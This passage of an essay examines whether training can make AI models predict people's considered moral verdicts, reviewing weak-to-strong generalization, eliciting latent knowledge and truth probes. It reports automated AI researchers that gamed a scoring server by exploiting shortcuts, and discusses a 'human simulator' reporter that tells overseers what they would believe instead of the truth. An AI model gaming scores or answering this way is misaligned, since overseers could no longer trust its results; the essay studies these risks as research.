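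In the third task, reward modelling, the models saw two responses to a ChatGPT user and had to predict which one a human rater had preferred. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even with a supervisor close to the student in size.

The reward modelling result matters most of the three for value prediction, because reward modelling is the only task whose answer is a person's preference. Science questions have answers that appear in many textbooks, and a chess position has a best move regardless of what anyone thinks. Predicting Ruth's verdict also means predicting what someone will favour, but reward modelling is less demanding because the raters' actual choices served as ground truth. A PGR of 100% would have meant predicting people's present preferences, without reflection, as well as the large model could.

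Burns and colleagues left the gap between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question, but one of their experiments offers a clue. They guessed that weak supervision works best when the concept is already salient to the student, meaning prominent in its internal representations, and that training on relevant text would make it more salient. When they first trained the student on the conversations and responses without preference labels, PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. It reached 30–40% when they also stopped training at the student's peak accuracy, which they called cheating because finding the peak requires the correct answers.

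If the guess is right, someone training a model on Ruth's verdicts might first have it read diaries, interviews and debates in which people change their minds about animals. That step would need no labels.

### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning penalizes a student for any departure from the label, including departures that correct the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues wanted students to keep some of their own opinion, so they mixed it into the target:

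Target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the supervisor assigns a 30% probability that an answer is right, and the student assigns 80%. The student's estimate rounds to 100%, so with α at 0.5, the mixed target is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100%, or 65%. The student would still answer yes with this target, whereas plain fine-tuning would pull it down to 30% and change its answer to no. The weight α starts at zero and grows during the first fifth of training, so the weak labels have the most influence at the beginning, when the student is learning what the task is.

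With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt small students. Later results are less impressive. EleutherAI found that it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, by amounts that could be chance, though its models were of sizes at which the original experiments had also shown little effect. Lang and colleagues got opposite results on different datasets with the same pair of models:

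| Dataset | Supervisor (GPT-2) | Plain fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% (PGR 46%) | 82.2% (PGR 61%) | 93.4% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 67.2% | 72.0% (PGR 21%) | 73.4% (PGR 27%) | 89.7% |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 64.9% | 65.9% (PGR 4%) | 62.2% (PGR −11%) | 89.9% |

GPT-2 was about equally accurate on SciQ and BoolQ, so label quality does not explain why the method helped on SciQ and hurt on BoolQ. A more likely reason is that the student's own answers were much worse on BoolQ. The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, which helps only if those predictions tend to be right. With a better supervisor, the same method improved PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

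Lang and colleagues proposed using the student's own answers more selectively. They trained the student to estimate how likely it was to know the answer to a question, kept its own answer where the estimate was high, and used an adjusted version of the weak label elsewhere. This gave the best PGR on all three datasets, although only 15% on BoolQ. They needed other questions with known answers to train the estimator. For Ruth, these would have to be questions people had already finished reflecting on.

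The confidence loss also requires knowing roughly what share of the answers are yes, because the threshold for rounding depends on it. The original team balanced their datasets so that about half the answers were yes, and set the threshold accordingly. But nobody knows in advance what share of ordinary practices people would condemn after long reflection.

### Which mistakes students copy

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues point out that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data should lead to this result, because it rewards copying. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it picked up the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 15 percentage points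 to PGR.

In EleutherAI's account, what the student learns depends on both the labels and its prior from pretraining. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's faulty rule than for the true one, but the prior favors the true rule, and a limited amount of training does not overcome it. If so, training on more and more labels from the same flawed supervisor could make the student worse.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers, since a larger model has more capacity to copy. They suspected that a small model's mistakes are hard for a large one to imitate. To find out how much this mattered, they built artificial supervisors that made different kinds of mistakes at the same rate.

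One supervisor could use only some of the internal features that a mid-sized model computes when it reads a science question, while its student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce every mistake, and it ended up hardly better than the supervisor. In another test, the researchers flipped some of the correct labels at random until the full set was no more accurate than that supervisor's labels. Nothing about a question indicated whether its label was wrong, so the errors had no pattern for the student to copy. The student became substantially more accurate than its training labels.

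A third experiment made copying trivial by ending each question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the student's. Average PGR on the language tasks fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 5% with the confidence loss. The models and error rates were the same as before, but the student could more easily tell what the supervisor would say.

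### How people differ from small models

These experiments give reason to worry about the first of two differences that Burns and colleagues identify between their set-up and human supervision. Pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at predicting what people write, but none at predicting what small language models output. A person's mistakes may therefore be much easier to imitate than GPT-2's, and the published PGRs may be too optimistic.

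The second disanalogy is that pretraining data already contain human-level work. When a small model supervises a large one on science questions, the large one has probably been trained on many correct answers to similar questions. A superhuman system would have no superhuman examples to learn from, so its knowledge might be harder to draw out. In one attempt to remove this advantage, the team used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from unlabelled pictures and had never seen a category name. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of images correctly, the better student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. Weak supervision can evidently draw out knowledge that was never put into words for the model, at least for recognizing objects.

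Both differences matter for value prediction. The pretraining text contains many quick moral opinions, so a model needs little help to imitate them. The text also includes accounts of people changing their minds, which could help a model predict reflection whose results we can check, but none describes someone who reflected for fifty years with full information.

The team planned to align an AI system well enough to do safety research, and did not offer its method as a way to find out what people should value. It explicitly assumed that this alignment is possible without first settling hard philosophical questions about human values. But it also made an assumption close to value prediction, that the model already has a concept such as honesty, extrapolated "in the way we would endorse if we could understand everything" that the model understands. The argument about Ruth is over whether a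 model has anything like this.

### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of question it had trained on. People often have to judge unfamiliar cases, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new type of machine. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) tested this situation by training a weak supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the student did worse than its supervisor.

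Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how far to rely on each. It trains the student in two stages:

1. The student trains only on cases where all the supervisors agree, and each supervisor counts equally.
2. The student trains on every case, using a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label. Training alternates between adjusting the student to fit the average and adjusting the weights to favour supervisors whose answers fit the student.

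Without the first stage, the student might favour whichever supervisor happened to agree with its initial guesses. The full method usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, even though it was given no correct answers.

On three image collections with natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations, RAVEN with three supervisors raised average PGR from 2% to 16%. The relative improvement was large, but accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 51.5%, with a ceiling of 81.2%.

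The team also ran an experiment on human preferences. The supervisors learned from comparisons in which people chose the more helpful response, and then labelled comparisons about which response was less harmful. The student trained on these labels, and another AI model judged its responses. The student's win rate was 61.4% with plain training and 64.0% with RAVEN, compared with 59.8% for the weak model and 67.0% for the ceiling, so RAVEN raised PGR from 22% to 59%. The shift from helpfulness to harmlessness apparently did little damage, because plain training had a PGR of only 23% even when the supervisors had learned from harmlessness comparisons. But students in the shifted condition had three times as many training examples, so the comparison is not fair.

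Ruth's snap judgments about fish may involve a shift of this kind, if she formed her reactions to suffering around people, dogs and cows. Asking several people would then help only if some of them judged fish better than others. Jeon and colleagues mostly used supervisors that differed only in their random starting points, and they doubt that this captures the variety of human annotators. If everyone Ruth knows misjudges fish in the same way, the cases they all agree on will include the ones they all get wrong.

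### Automated researchers and the score they could see

By 2026, AI systems were developing weak-to-strong methods themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had a place to run experiments, a forum for sharing results and a server that returned the PGR of any method they submitted. The student model had 4 billion parameters and the supervisor had half a billion. Two human researchers had already spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods, and their best PGR on a set of chat tasks was 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

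Their best method also did well on tasks it had not been developed for, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with Anthropic's own training system, they found no statistically significant improvement. They thought this might be because they had used a simple scoring method and tried only one idea. They also noted that the automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

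Some copies of Claude cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer and ignore the supervisor. Another ran the programs whose correctness it was supposed to predict. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that outperform human researchers at this kind of work. For value prediction, the 0.97 is evidence that much better methods exist than the ones people had tried. It is weaker evidence that anyone could find them for Ruth, because the agents succeeded by repeatedly submitting ideas and seeing how each one scored against the correct answers. A similar search is possible for a month of reflection, if enough people complete one. The winning method might not work for fifty years of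 reflection, just as a method for chat might not work for code, but in the fifty-year case nobody could check the result.

### Pretraining and confident mistakes

If weak supervision works by eliciting knowledge a model already has, it should fail on models with little knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 471 copies of two open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in pretraining. Models with 1 billion parameters supervised these copies on two sets of preference comparisons, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

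The earliest copies failed to beat their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and their accuracy improved for a while before levelling off and fluctuating. Success correlated with how well a simple classifier could read the preferences from the model's internal activity before the weak training began. This supports the elicitation account for preferences, where the original results were poorest.

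The levelling off matters as well. Yao and colleagues analysed a simplified mathematical model of the process and derived an upper limit on how far the student ends up from the truth. After long training, the limit on the squared distance approaches

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here μ measures how strongly the correct answer attracts the student, G bounds the noise in individual training steps, δ is the step size, and φ bounds the systematic bias that the supervisor adds. Smaller steps shrink the first term because random disturbances average out. The second term is the error this model allows for the supervisor's consistent bias. It stays the same however small the steps are, and it quadruples if the bias doubles.

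A strong model can also be wrong when it departs from its weak supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the strong model was confidently wrong about which response people preferred while the weak model was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", though it implies no intention to deceive. They tested all eight combinations of two ways of training the weak model, two ways of training the strong model and two preference datasets. Such cases made up between 0.2% and 16.2% of the strong model's errors in seven combinations, and 45.7% in the eighth.

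The share tended to be higher when the strong model's confidence varied more, but the researchers call their evidence exploratory because it consists of eight data points from one family of models. The result is still relevant to the confidence loss, which rewards a student for making confident predictions. Suppose Ruth is undecided after a month and a model predicts with 95% confidence that she will come to oppose fish farming. The model may have correctly predicted a view she hasn't reached yet, or it may be making one of these mistakes, and we can't tell which from its confidence.

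### Safety, toxicity and privacy

Most of these experiments used factual questions or general preferences between responses. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, used tasks closer to value judgments. In the safety and legal tasks, the smallest version of GPT-2 supervised the next size up. The legal task was to identify issues of citizens' privacy. They report weak-to-strong generalization in all three areas. In the toxicity task, the students' continuations of text were significantly less toxic than their supervisors'. An earlier version of the study, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), refers to the three areas as types of value.

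The effect therefore extends beyond questions with textbook answers. But the pilot used very small models of similar size, and in chess, weak supervision worked best when the models were close in size. The pilot's targets were also standards that somebody had already settled, such as what counts as toxic. A model can learn to apply such a standard more consistently than its supervisor without predicting how anyone's standards would change.

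### Hasty verdicts as weak labels

The same design could test value prediction directly, though none of these studies did so. Researchers would ask many people like Ruth for a hasty verdict on farmed fish and other questions, then ask again after they had reflected for a month. The hasty verdicts would be the weak labels and the considered ones the ground truth. Researchers would train one model on each set and test both on new people. Suppose the new people's own hasty verdicts match their considered ones 70% of the time. If the model trained on hasty verdicts correctly predicts the considered ones 73% of the time, and the model trained on considered verdicts does so 80% of the time, the PGR is (73 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 30%.

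The result would depend heavily on the kind of mistakes people make in a hurry. Some are random, as when Ruth misreads the question or answers it in a bad mood. If 30% of all hasty verdicts were wrong for such reasons, 70% of the verdicts about fish would still be right, and a model could learn the considered view from them, much as students in the experiments learned from randomly flipped labels.

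But much of the error in hurried moral judgments probably follows a pattern. Ruth eats salmon, so it suits her to think that salmon farming is fine. Fish do not scream or have expressive faces, so their suffering comes to mind less readily than a dog's. She has heard the usual defence of fish farming many times and the usual criticism once. Most people she knows are in the same position. If these influences produced the errors, the wrong 30% would cluster, and might include nearly every verdict about fish. The simple rule that harm to fish hardly matters would then fit the labels well, and a model trained on them would find it.

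That rule would also be easy for a language model to learn, because people have often written down the same hurried opinions. Additional hasty verdicts would only confirm it, and asking more people would not help if they shared the bias. A few considered verdicts on the questions where haste misleads most could help. But choosing those questions requires knowing where haste misleads most, and nobody knows that for reflection deeper than anyone has carried out.

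## Does training teach the truth or the supervisor's opinion?

According to the second premise, models do well after training on easy or faulty labels because supervision draws out what they already know and makes them follow the truth. But a model could earn many of the same scores by predicting what its supervisor would say.

### How little the labels could teach

The best argument for elicitation is that a handful of labels can't contain the knowledge a model displays after seeing them. Hase and colleagues got most of their improvement on college questions from ten solved examples. The answer to a question with four options carries at most 2 bits of information, so ten answers carry at most 20. That is too little to hold college science, but it is enough to pick out one of about a million (2^20) ways of responding to a question, such as giving the true answer or giving the popular one.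 The examples indicate which way of responding the user wants.

If labels only select something a model has already learned, the model may be able to do without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which a pretrained model labels examples itself, searching for labels that are consistent and that it can predict from one another, and is then trained on them. The researchers used this method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and compared it with one trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two scored similarly on average, but the assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

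Twenty bits of labels can separate a million rules only if the rules answer the ten questions differently. If two rules agree on every training case, the labels can't distinguish them, however many there are. A rival generalization is a rule that fits the training cases as well as the intended rule but gives different answers on some other cases.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Language models process text in a series of layers, and probes from layer 4 on were nearly perfect on these sentences. But on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," probes from layers 4 to 10 labeled almost all the true statements false and the false ones true. Detecting only whether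 the city and the country belong together would produce exactly this pattern. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of sentence.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more worrying rival. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But some plans are too complicated for them to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. The predictor could hardly predict the resulting video without representing the trick somewhere in its internal state.

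The designers therefore add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. They train it on simple cases in which people can be confident about what happened, and hope that it will answer honestly in complicated ones. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in training:

- The direct translator finds out from the predictor's state where the diamond is and puts that into human terms.
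- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

The honest reporter and the human simulator disagree only when a plan would fool people, which is when an honest answer matters most. If the training labels are all correct, both reporters fit them equally well. If people make mistakes in the labels, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes, much as some of the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments did.

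In a post from the same year, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano explained why training might produce either one. A model could naturally learn to answer honestly if there is a simple way to translate what it knows into words. But it may have to build that translation from scratch, whereas a model that already predicts people can reuse that machinery to please its supervisors. He had the impression that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected capable models to generalize honestly, and that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole approach. Neither the post nor the report estimates how likely the bad outcome is. Christiano and his colleagues wanted methods that work even in the worst case, so they rejected a method if they found one plausible way it could fail.

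The point about reusing machinery applies strongly to language models, because pretraining trains them to predict what people write. It needs restating for value prediction, though, because the intended answer is itself a simulation of a person. The model should simulate Ruth after fifty years of reflection, but it might instead simulate Ruth after a month, or a typical essayist writing about fish.

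### Trying to rule out the simulator

As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then supply the labels. The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss, so a reporter that simulates an observer now gets some training cases wrong. But a reporter that simulates a much more careful human, who checks for every trick a person could think of, still gets those cases right. It fails only when the AI system uses a trick that depends on something no human understands.

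The equivalent for Ruth would be to add verdicts from people who had spent a year on the question. Training would then penalize a model that never simulates more than a month of reflection. A model that simulates a year would pass, but it might be wrong about everything people would conclude after that. The added verdicts would still be useful to someone who needs to predict the results of eighteen months of reflection.

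Another approach is to reward some property that an honest reporter should have. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many situations that fit what the camera shows. Similarly, a model rewarded for making its predictions more personal could invent a different, plausible story of moral development for each person. Ruth's would mention her salmon and her visit to the farm without being any more likely to be true.

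### Alice, Bob and the hundred dollars

In 2023, researchers began to design experiments in which the truth and a rival rule would give different answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 24 = 65.

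The team then trained probes on the models' internal activity, using only Alice's easiest questions, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that had learned to recognize the truth should still give the right answer, while one that had learned to predict the model's output should give Bob's.

A probe's AUROC is the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A probe trained on Bob's labels scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which closes about three quarters of the gap between the first two scores. The models therefore still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe could find it after training on a few labeled easy questions.

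This is the clearest support for the second premise, but the result depended on which layers the team probed. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking Bob. The team also knew that every model had the correct answers, because they had fine-tuned them in through Alice, which nobody can do for Ruth at fifty years.

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied what reward models learn from training when nobody has planted the answer. They fine-tuned models on one kind of task and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of tasks. In every task, the model judged which of two responses better followed an instruction. In one of the more impressive results, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python programming judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, so it seemed to have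 learned what following an instruction means.

Other tests suggested that the model had learned something else. When an instruction offered $100 for disobeying it, a model trained on ordinary instructions preferred the disobedient response. Reward models also preferred answers that repeated human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues compared their choices with a simple rule that always picks the response to which the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but with the correct answer on only 66%.

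The team collected 15 of the most difficult pairs into a benchmark. On six of them, even the best of seven training methods scored about the same as chance or worse. Larger models did better when the new task was very different from the training task, but not when the test was designed to expose a rival rule. These models are several generations old, and a current one would probably not be misled by the hundred dollars. The design is still useful because it tests models on questions where the two rules give different answers. Before those questions were written, high accuracy on distant subjects had looked like proof that a model had learned the intended rule.

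### When something else stands out more

Clymer and colleagues suggested that features common in pretraining text are more salient to a model, so it learns to use them first, but they had only weak evidence. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a similar idea on newer models. They used methods that need no labels, along with a probe trained on easy comparisons of numbers. In one task, telling a correct solution to a math problem from an incorrect one, they sometimes added that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

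They also used comments by politicians and others, each labelled for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a comment was true, nearly every method sorted the comments by political leaning instead. In terms of the 20-bit argument, these methods chose a concept the model already had, but it was the wrong one.

A third experiment mixed solutions to math problems with political value claims. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and scores near the middle to the value claims, which the model cannot settle. Every method scored the value claims about as confidently as the math, including some that separated correct solutions from incorrect ones well. A model asked for Ruth's fifty-year verdict might give an equally confident answer without any basis for it.

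Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, and their models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so the results don't refute the work on Claude 4 Sonnet. But they warn that such a failure would go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to these methods when they have no correct answers to check the results against.

The evidence from probes is more encouraging when the training examples are varied. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth, which were definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all these cases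 together, including the changed answers, did well on each. The model seems to have a general representation of truth, but a probe trained on a single domain may miss it. Ying and colleagues also found that the problem was worse in chatbots than in the pretrained models they came from. In their main model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the changed answers in the pretrained version and 0.62 in the chat version.

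The ethical statements describe behaviour that people generally recognize as right or wrong, such as giving a jury correct information. Moral truth and common opinion coincide on these examples, so a probe could be detecting either, and the result for ethics doesn't show that models represent moral truth. Moral truth and common opinion might differ on farmed fish, where long reflection may overturn the common view.

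### Four rules for predicting Ruth

Suppose Ruth decides, after a month of reflection, that eating farmed fish is wrong unless the farm stuns the fish before slaughter. A developer then fine-tunes a model on the verdicts that she and many people like her reached after up to a month of reflection. At least four rules could fit this data, and all four predict Ruth's verdict on farmed fish.

| What the model predicts | Answer for fifty years with full information | Relevant pretraining text |
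|---|---|---|
| What Ruth would in fact endorse | Wrong for some species however the farm treats them, fine for others | None from anyone who has reflected this deeply |
| What Ruth now expects to endorse | Wrong unless the farm stuns the fish, as she thought after a month | People saying what they believe and expect to go on believing |
| What readers find wise-sounding | No simple answer, but people owe fish gratitude and restraint | Essays, sermons and memoirs that readers admired |
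| The model's own moral view, given the same information | Always wrong | Moral arguments about animals from every side |

Only a model that predicts what Ruth would in fact endorse does what the developer wants, though whether there is a fact about that is a separate problem. Predicting what she now expects to endorse is closest to the human simulator, since it depends on what a person can see from her present position. Training is more likely to reward predicting what sounds wise if people grade the long-range predictions by reading them.

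In the vault, researchers want to know what the model itself believes about the diamond, but in value prediction they want to know what Ruth would believe. If they applied a perfect truth probe to "Eating farmed fish is wrong," they would learn only what the model thinks. They could apply it instead to "Ruth would conclude after fifty years that eating farmed fish is wrong," but that statement is much more complicated than any in the experiments. The premise that training makes a model follow the truth is therefore ambiguous for value prediction, since the truth about ethics and the truth about Ruth may differ.

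No experiment has compared how easily models learn these four rules, and the table alone gives little basis for a guess, but there is a reason to expect pretraining to favour what sounds wise. Nearly every account of long reflection in the training text was written for readers, and the widely copied ones are those that readers liked. So a model has few chances to learn the difference between where reflection leads and what makes a good account of it. The accounts are probably also a biased sample. Someone who becomes a vegan after thinking about animals for thirty years is probably more likely to write a memoir about it than someone who still eats animals after thinking for just as long.

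The model's own moral view could be just as easy for a chatbot to learn, because developers have already fine-tuned the chatbot to apply certain moral standards. Predicting what Ruth expects requires some information about her, but people state their expectations often and clearly. What she would actually endorse is probably the hardest of the four to learn.

Fortunately, the rules that give the same prediction for Ruth will give different predictions for other people, even within a month. Some people will reach a verdict they didn't expect, or one that sounds callous or silly, or one that the model's own view rules out. Researchers should score these people separately, as Mallen and colleagues did with the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree. If only one person in ten ends the month with an unexpected verdict, a model that always predicts what people expect will be right 90% of the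 time. A model that works through people's reasoning might score lower overall and still be the better guide to longer reflection.

### Asking for a text that nobody has written

The worry about wise-sounding answers applies especially to a proposal in Oleg Trott's online post *Alignment*. Trott suggested giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what a chosen person would have wanted after careful consideration. He thought prompting alone could turn the model into an agent with this goal, and that a smarter model would understand the goal better.

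A commenter objected that a pretrained model continues a text the way such texts usually continue. If the text begins with the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory," the most likely continuation is fiction, because there are no prompt factories. If it begins like blueprints for a working fusion power plant, the continuation will be fictional or wrong, because nobody knows how to build one. A better predictor recognizes this more reliably, so greater capability makes the problem worse. The commenter did not have this worry about a proof that there are infinitely many primes, since the internet contains many correct ones. Ruth's verdict after fifty years of fully informed reflection is more like the fusion plant, because any existing text that claims to report such a verdict is made up, and a good predictor would make one up too.

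Trott replied that one could interpret a language model as absorbing the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors. The commenter agreed that it does but said the model would use this knowledge to predict the fabrication more accurately.

A better reply is that the objection applies to a pretrained model that has only been prompted, and further training can change what its output is optimized for. For example, Claude wrote a million lines of working Rust for Bun that were not in its training text. A model fine-tuned on real verdicts is penalized whenever it predicts a good story and Ruth does something duller. With enough such cases, it should stop writing stories about what people conclude in a month.

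This reply answers the objection when the results of reflection can be checked. It is weaker for predictions about fifty years of reflection, because there are no real verdicts against which to penalize a fabricated one. The programming example also had a test suite, which exposed code that merely looked right. For the longest predictions, we have to hope that the model keeps predicting the person when a request looks unlike anything in its fine-tuning, instead of reverting to what such texts usually say.

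### Remembering the answer or working it out

In the vault example, there is good reason to think the predictor has latent knowledge of the tampering, because its training rewarded correct predictions of the camera's images and it had to account for the tampering to make them. No one has rewarded a model for knowing what a person would think after fifty years with full information, so it is unclear whether a model has any latent knowledge of this to elicit.

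Ruth's fifty years of reflection will never take place, but that alone doesn't prevent a model from predicting them accurately. The vault's system evaluates many plans and carries out only one, so most of its predictions are about things that never happen. They can still be accurate, because the system has data on the results of similar plans. In the same way, a model might be able to predict how Ruth would have reacted if the fish farm had refused to let her in.

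A model can also know an answer that never appears in its training text. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model presumably inferred it from the hints. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

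A model could conceivably have inferred in this way where informed people end up on farmed fish, if the evidence points strongly in one direction. It seems more likely to have only facts about fish, arguments on each side, and a sense of how people like Ruth respond to arguments. To predict her verdict, it would have to combine these over many steps, each of which would change Ruth before she takes the next. Elicitation can't reveal the result of a calculation the model hasn't done, but can at most get the model to start the right one.

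Poulis and colleagues found that probes for truth are much less reliable when a model has to work something out. They used statements that all drew on the same knowledge of which cities are in which countries. Probes trained on single facts generalized well to negated facts and pairs of facts, but not to statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany," followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained information about the right answer, but training on the easier examples did not produce a probe that could detect it reliably. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

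These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes read their activity only at the end of each statement. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop. A current model would write out its reasoning first, and could easily count five cities. It might reason through Ruth's case the same way, describing what she reads in her second year and how it affects her. People could then check whether individual steps were plausible, but not whether Ruth would really take them. If the model took one step for each of the fifty years, with an independent 95% chance of getting each right, it would get them all right about 8% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic if different paths lead to the same verdict, and too optimistic if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

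Christiano and colleagues did not plan to rely on such calculations, and they don't expect an AI system to predict what people in the distant future will think "in any detail at all". In their sketch of how to use honest answers, a person chooses whom to trust with the next decision, usually a version of themselves from the near future. That person then chooses whom to trust next, and so on, until someone is wise enough to judge the far future. The AI system would need a rough understanding of this process, but its main job would be to keep people safe and their options open while they reflected for themselves.

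A simple experiment could show how much of a prediction is recall, at least for a month of reflection. Researchers would ask a model to predict people's verdicts twice, once immediately and once after writing out how each person's views might develop. If the immediate predictions were just as accurate, the model would probably be relying on patterns it had already learned. If writing out the steps made the predictions much more accurate, the model would be working out at least part of the answer as it wrote, and researchers should expect more mistakes as the number of steps grows.

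## Is deep reflection a harder version of the same task?

A 200-line proof is harder to write than a 10-line one, but the same rules of logic decide whether each is correct. The third premise requires Ruth's fifty years of reflection to be a harder version of her month in the same way. The extra reflection would have to add work without changing the standard for judging the answer, and there would have to be a right answer at the end.

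Deeper reflection can mean more time, more facts, more arguments, more influence from other people, or a change in Ruth's character or concepts. These usually come together, but some are much more like a harder version of the same task than others. A rough test is whether Ruth, before taking a step, would accept the later verdict as an improvement if she could see how she would reach it. For example, a student who finds a mistake in her old proof accepts the correction under rules she already used.

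### More time and more facts

Suppose Ruth gets another afternoon to think but no new information. She may notice that she holds three views that cannot all be true:

- It is wrong to let a dog suffocate for the sake of a meal.
- It is fine to let a salmon suffocate for one.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives a similar example about a drowning child and an expensive suit. Finding the inconsistency is like finding an error in a proof. Repairing it is different, because logic allows Ruth to give up any of the three views. If she is much less sure of one than of the others, she can use the extra time to discover what she is already committed to. Otherwise she has to choose which view to give up, and her mood that afternoon may determine her choice.

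The comparison fits best when reflection corrects a factual mistake. Suppose Ruth buys salmon from a certain farm because she wrongly thinks it stuns its fish before slaughter. She already wants to avoid cruelty, so an inspector who told her the truth would be correcting her by her own standard. In Carlsmith's version, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot that feels nothing. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which reflection would change someone's attitudes, and he thinks Alfred's is basically the only one that is a straightforward factual mistake. Most of the others involve a choice about which of the person's own attitudes should take priority.

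A fact can change Ruth's verdict only if the verdict depends on it, and many people believe that theirs don't. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) surveyed about 1,000 US workers on contentious moral questions such as abortion. A substantial fraction said that their moral beliefs would stay the same even if they changed their minds about a factor the researchers considered relevant, such as whether a fetus is conscious. Ruth might say that she would go on eating salmon even if she learned that they feel pain. If she is right about herself, further research on fish won't affect her verdict, and a model could predict it without the results. But the respondents were only predicting their own reactions, and Ruth may be wrong about hers if she has never watched a fish suffocate.

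### Arguments and the order they come in

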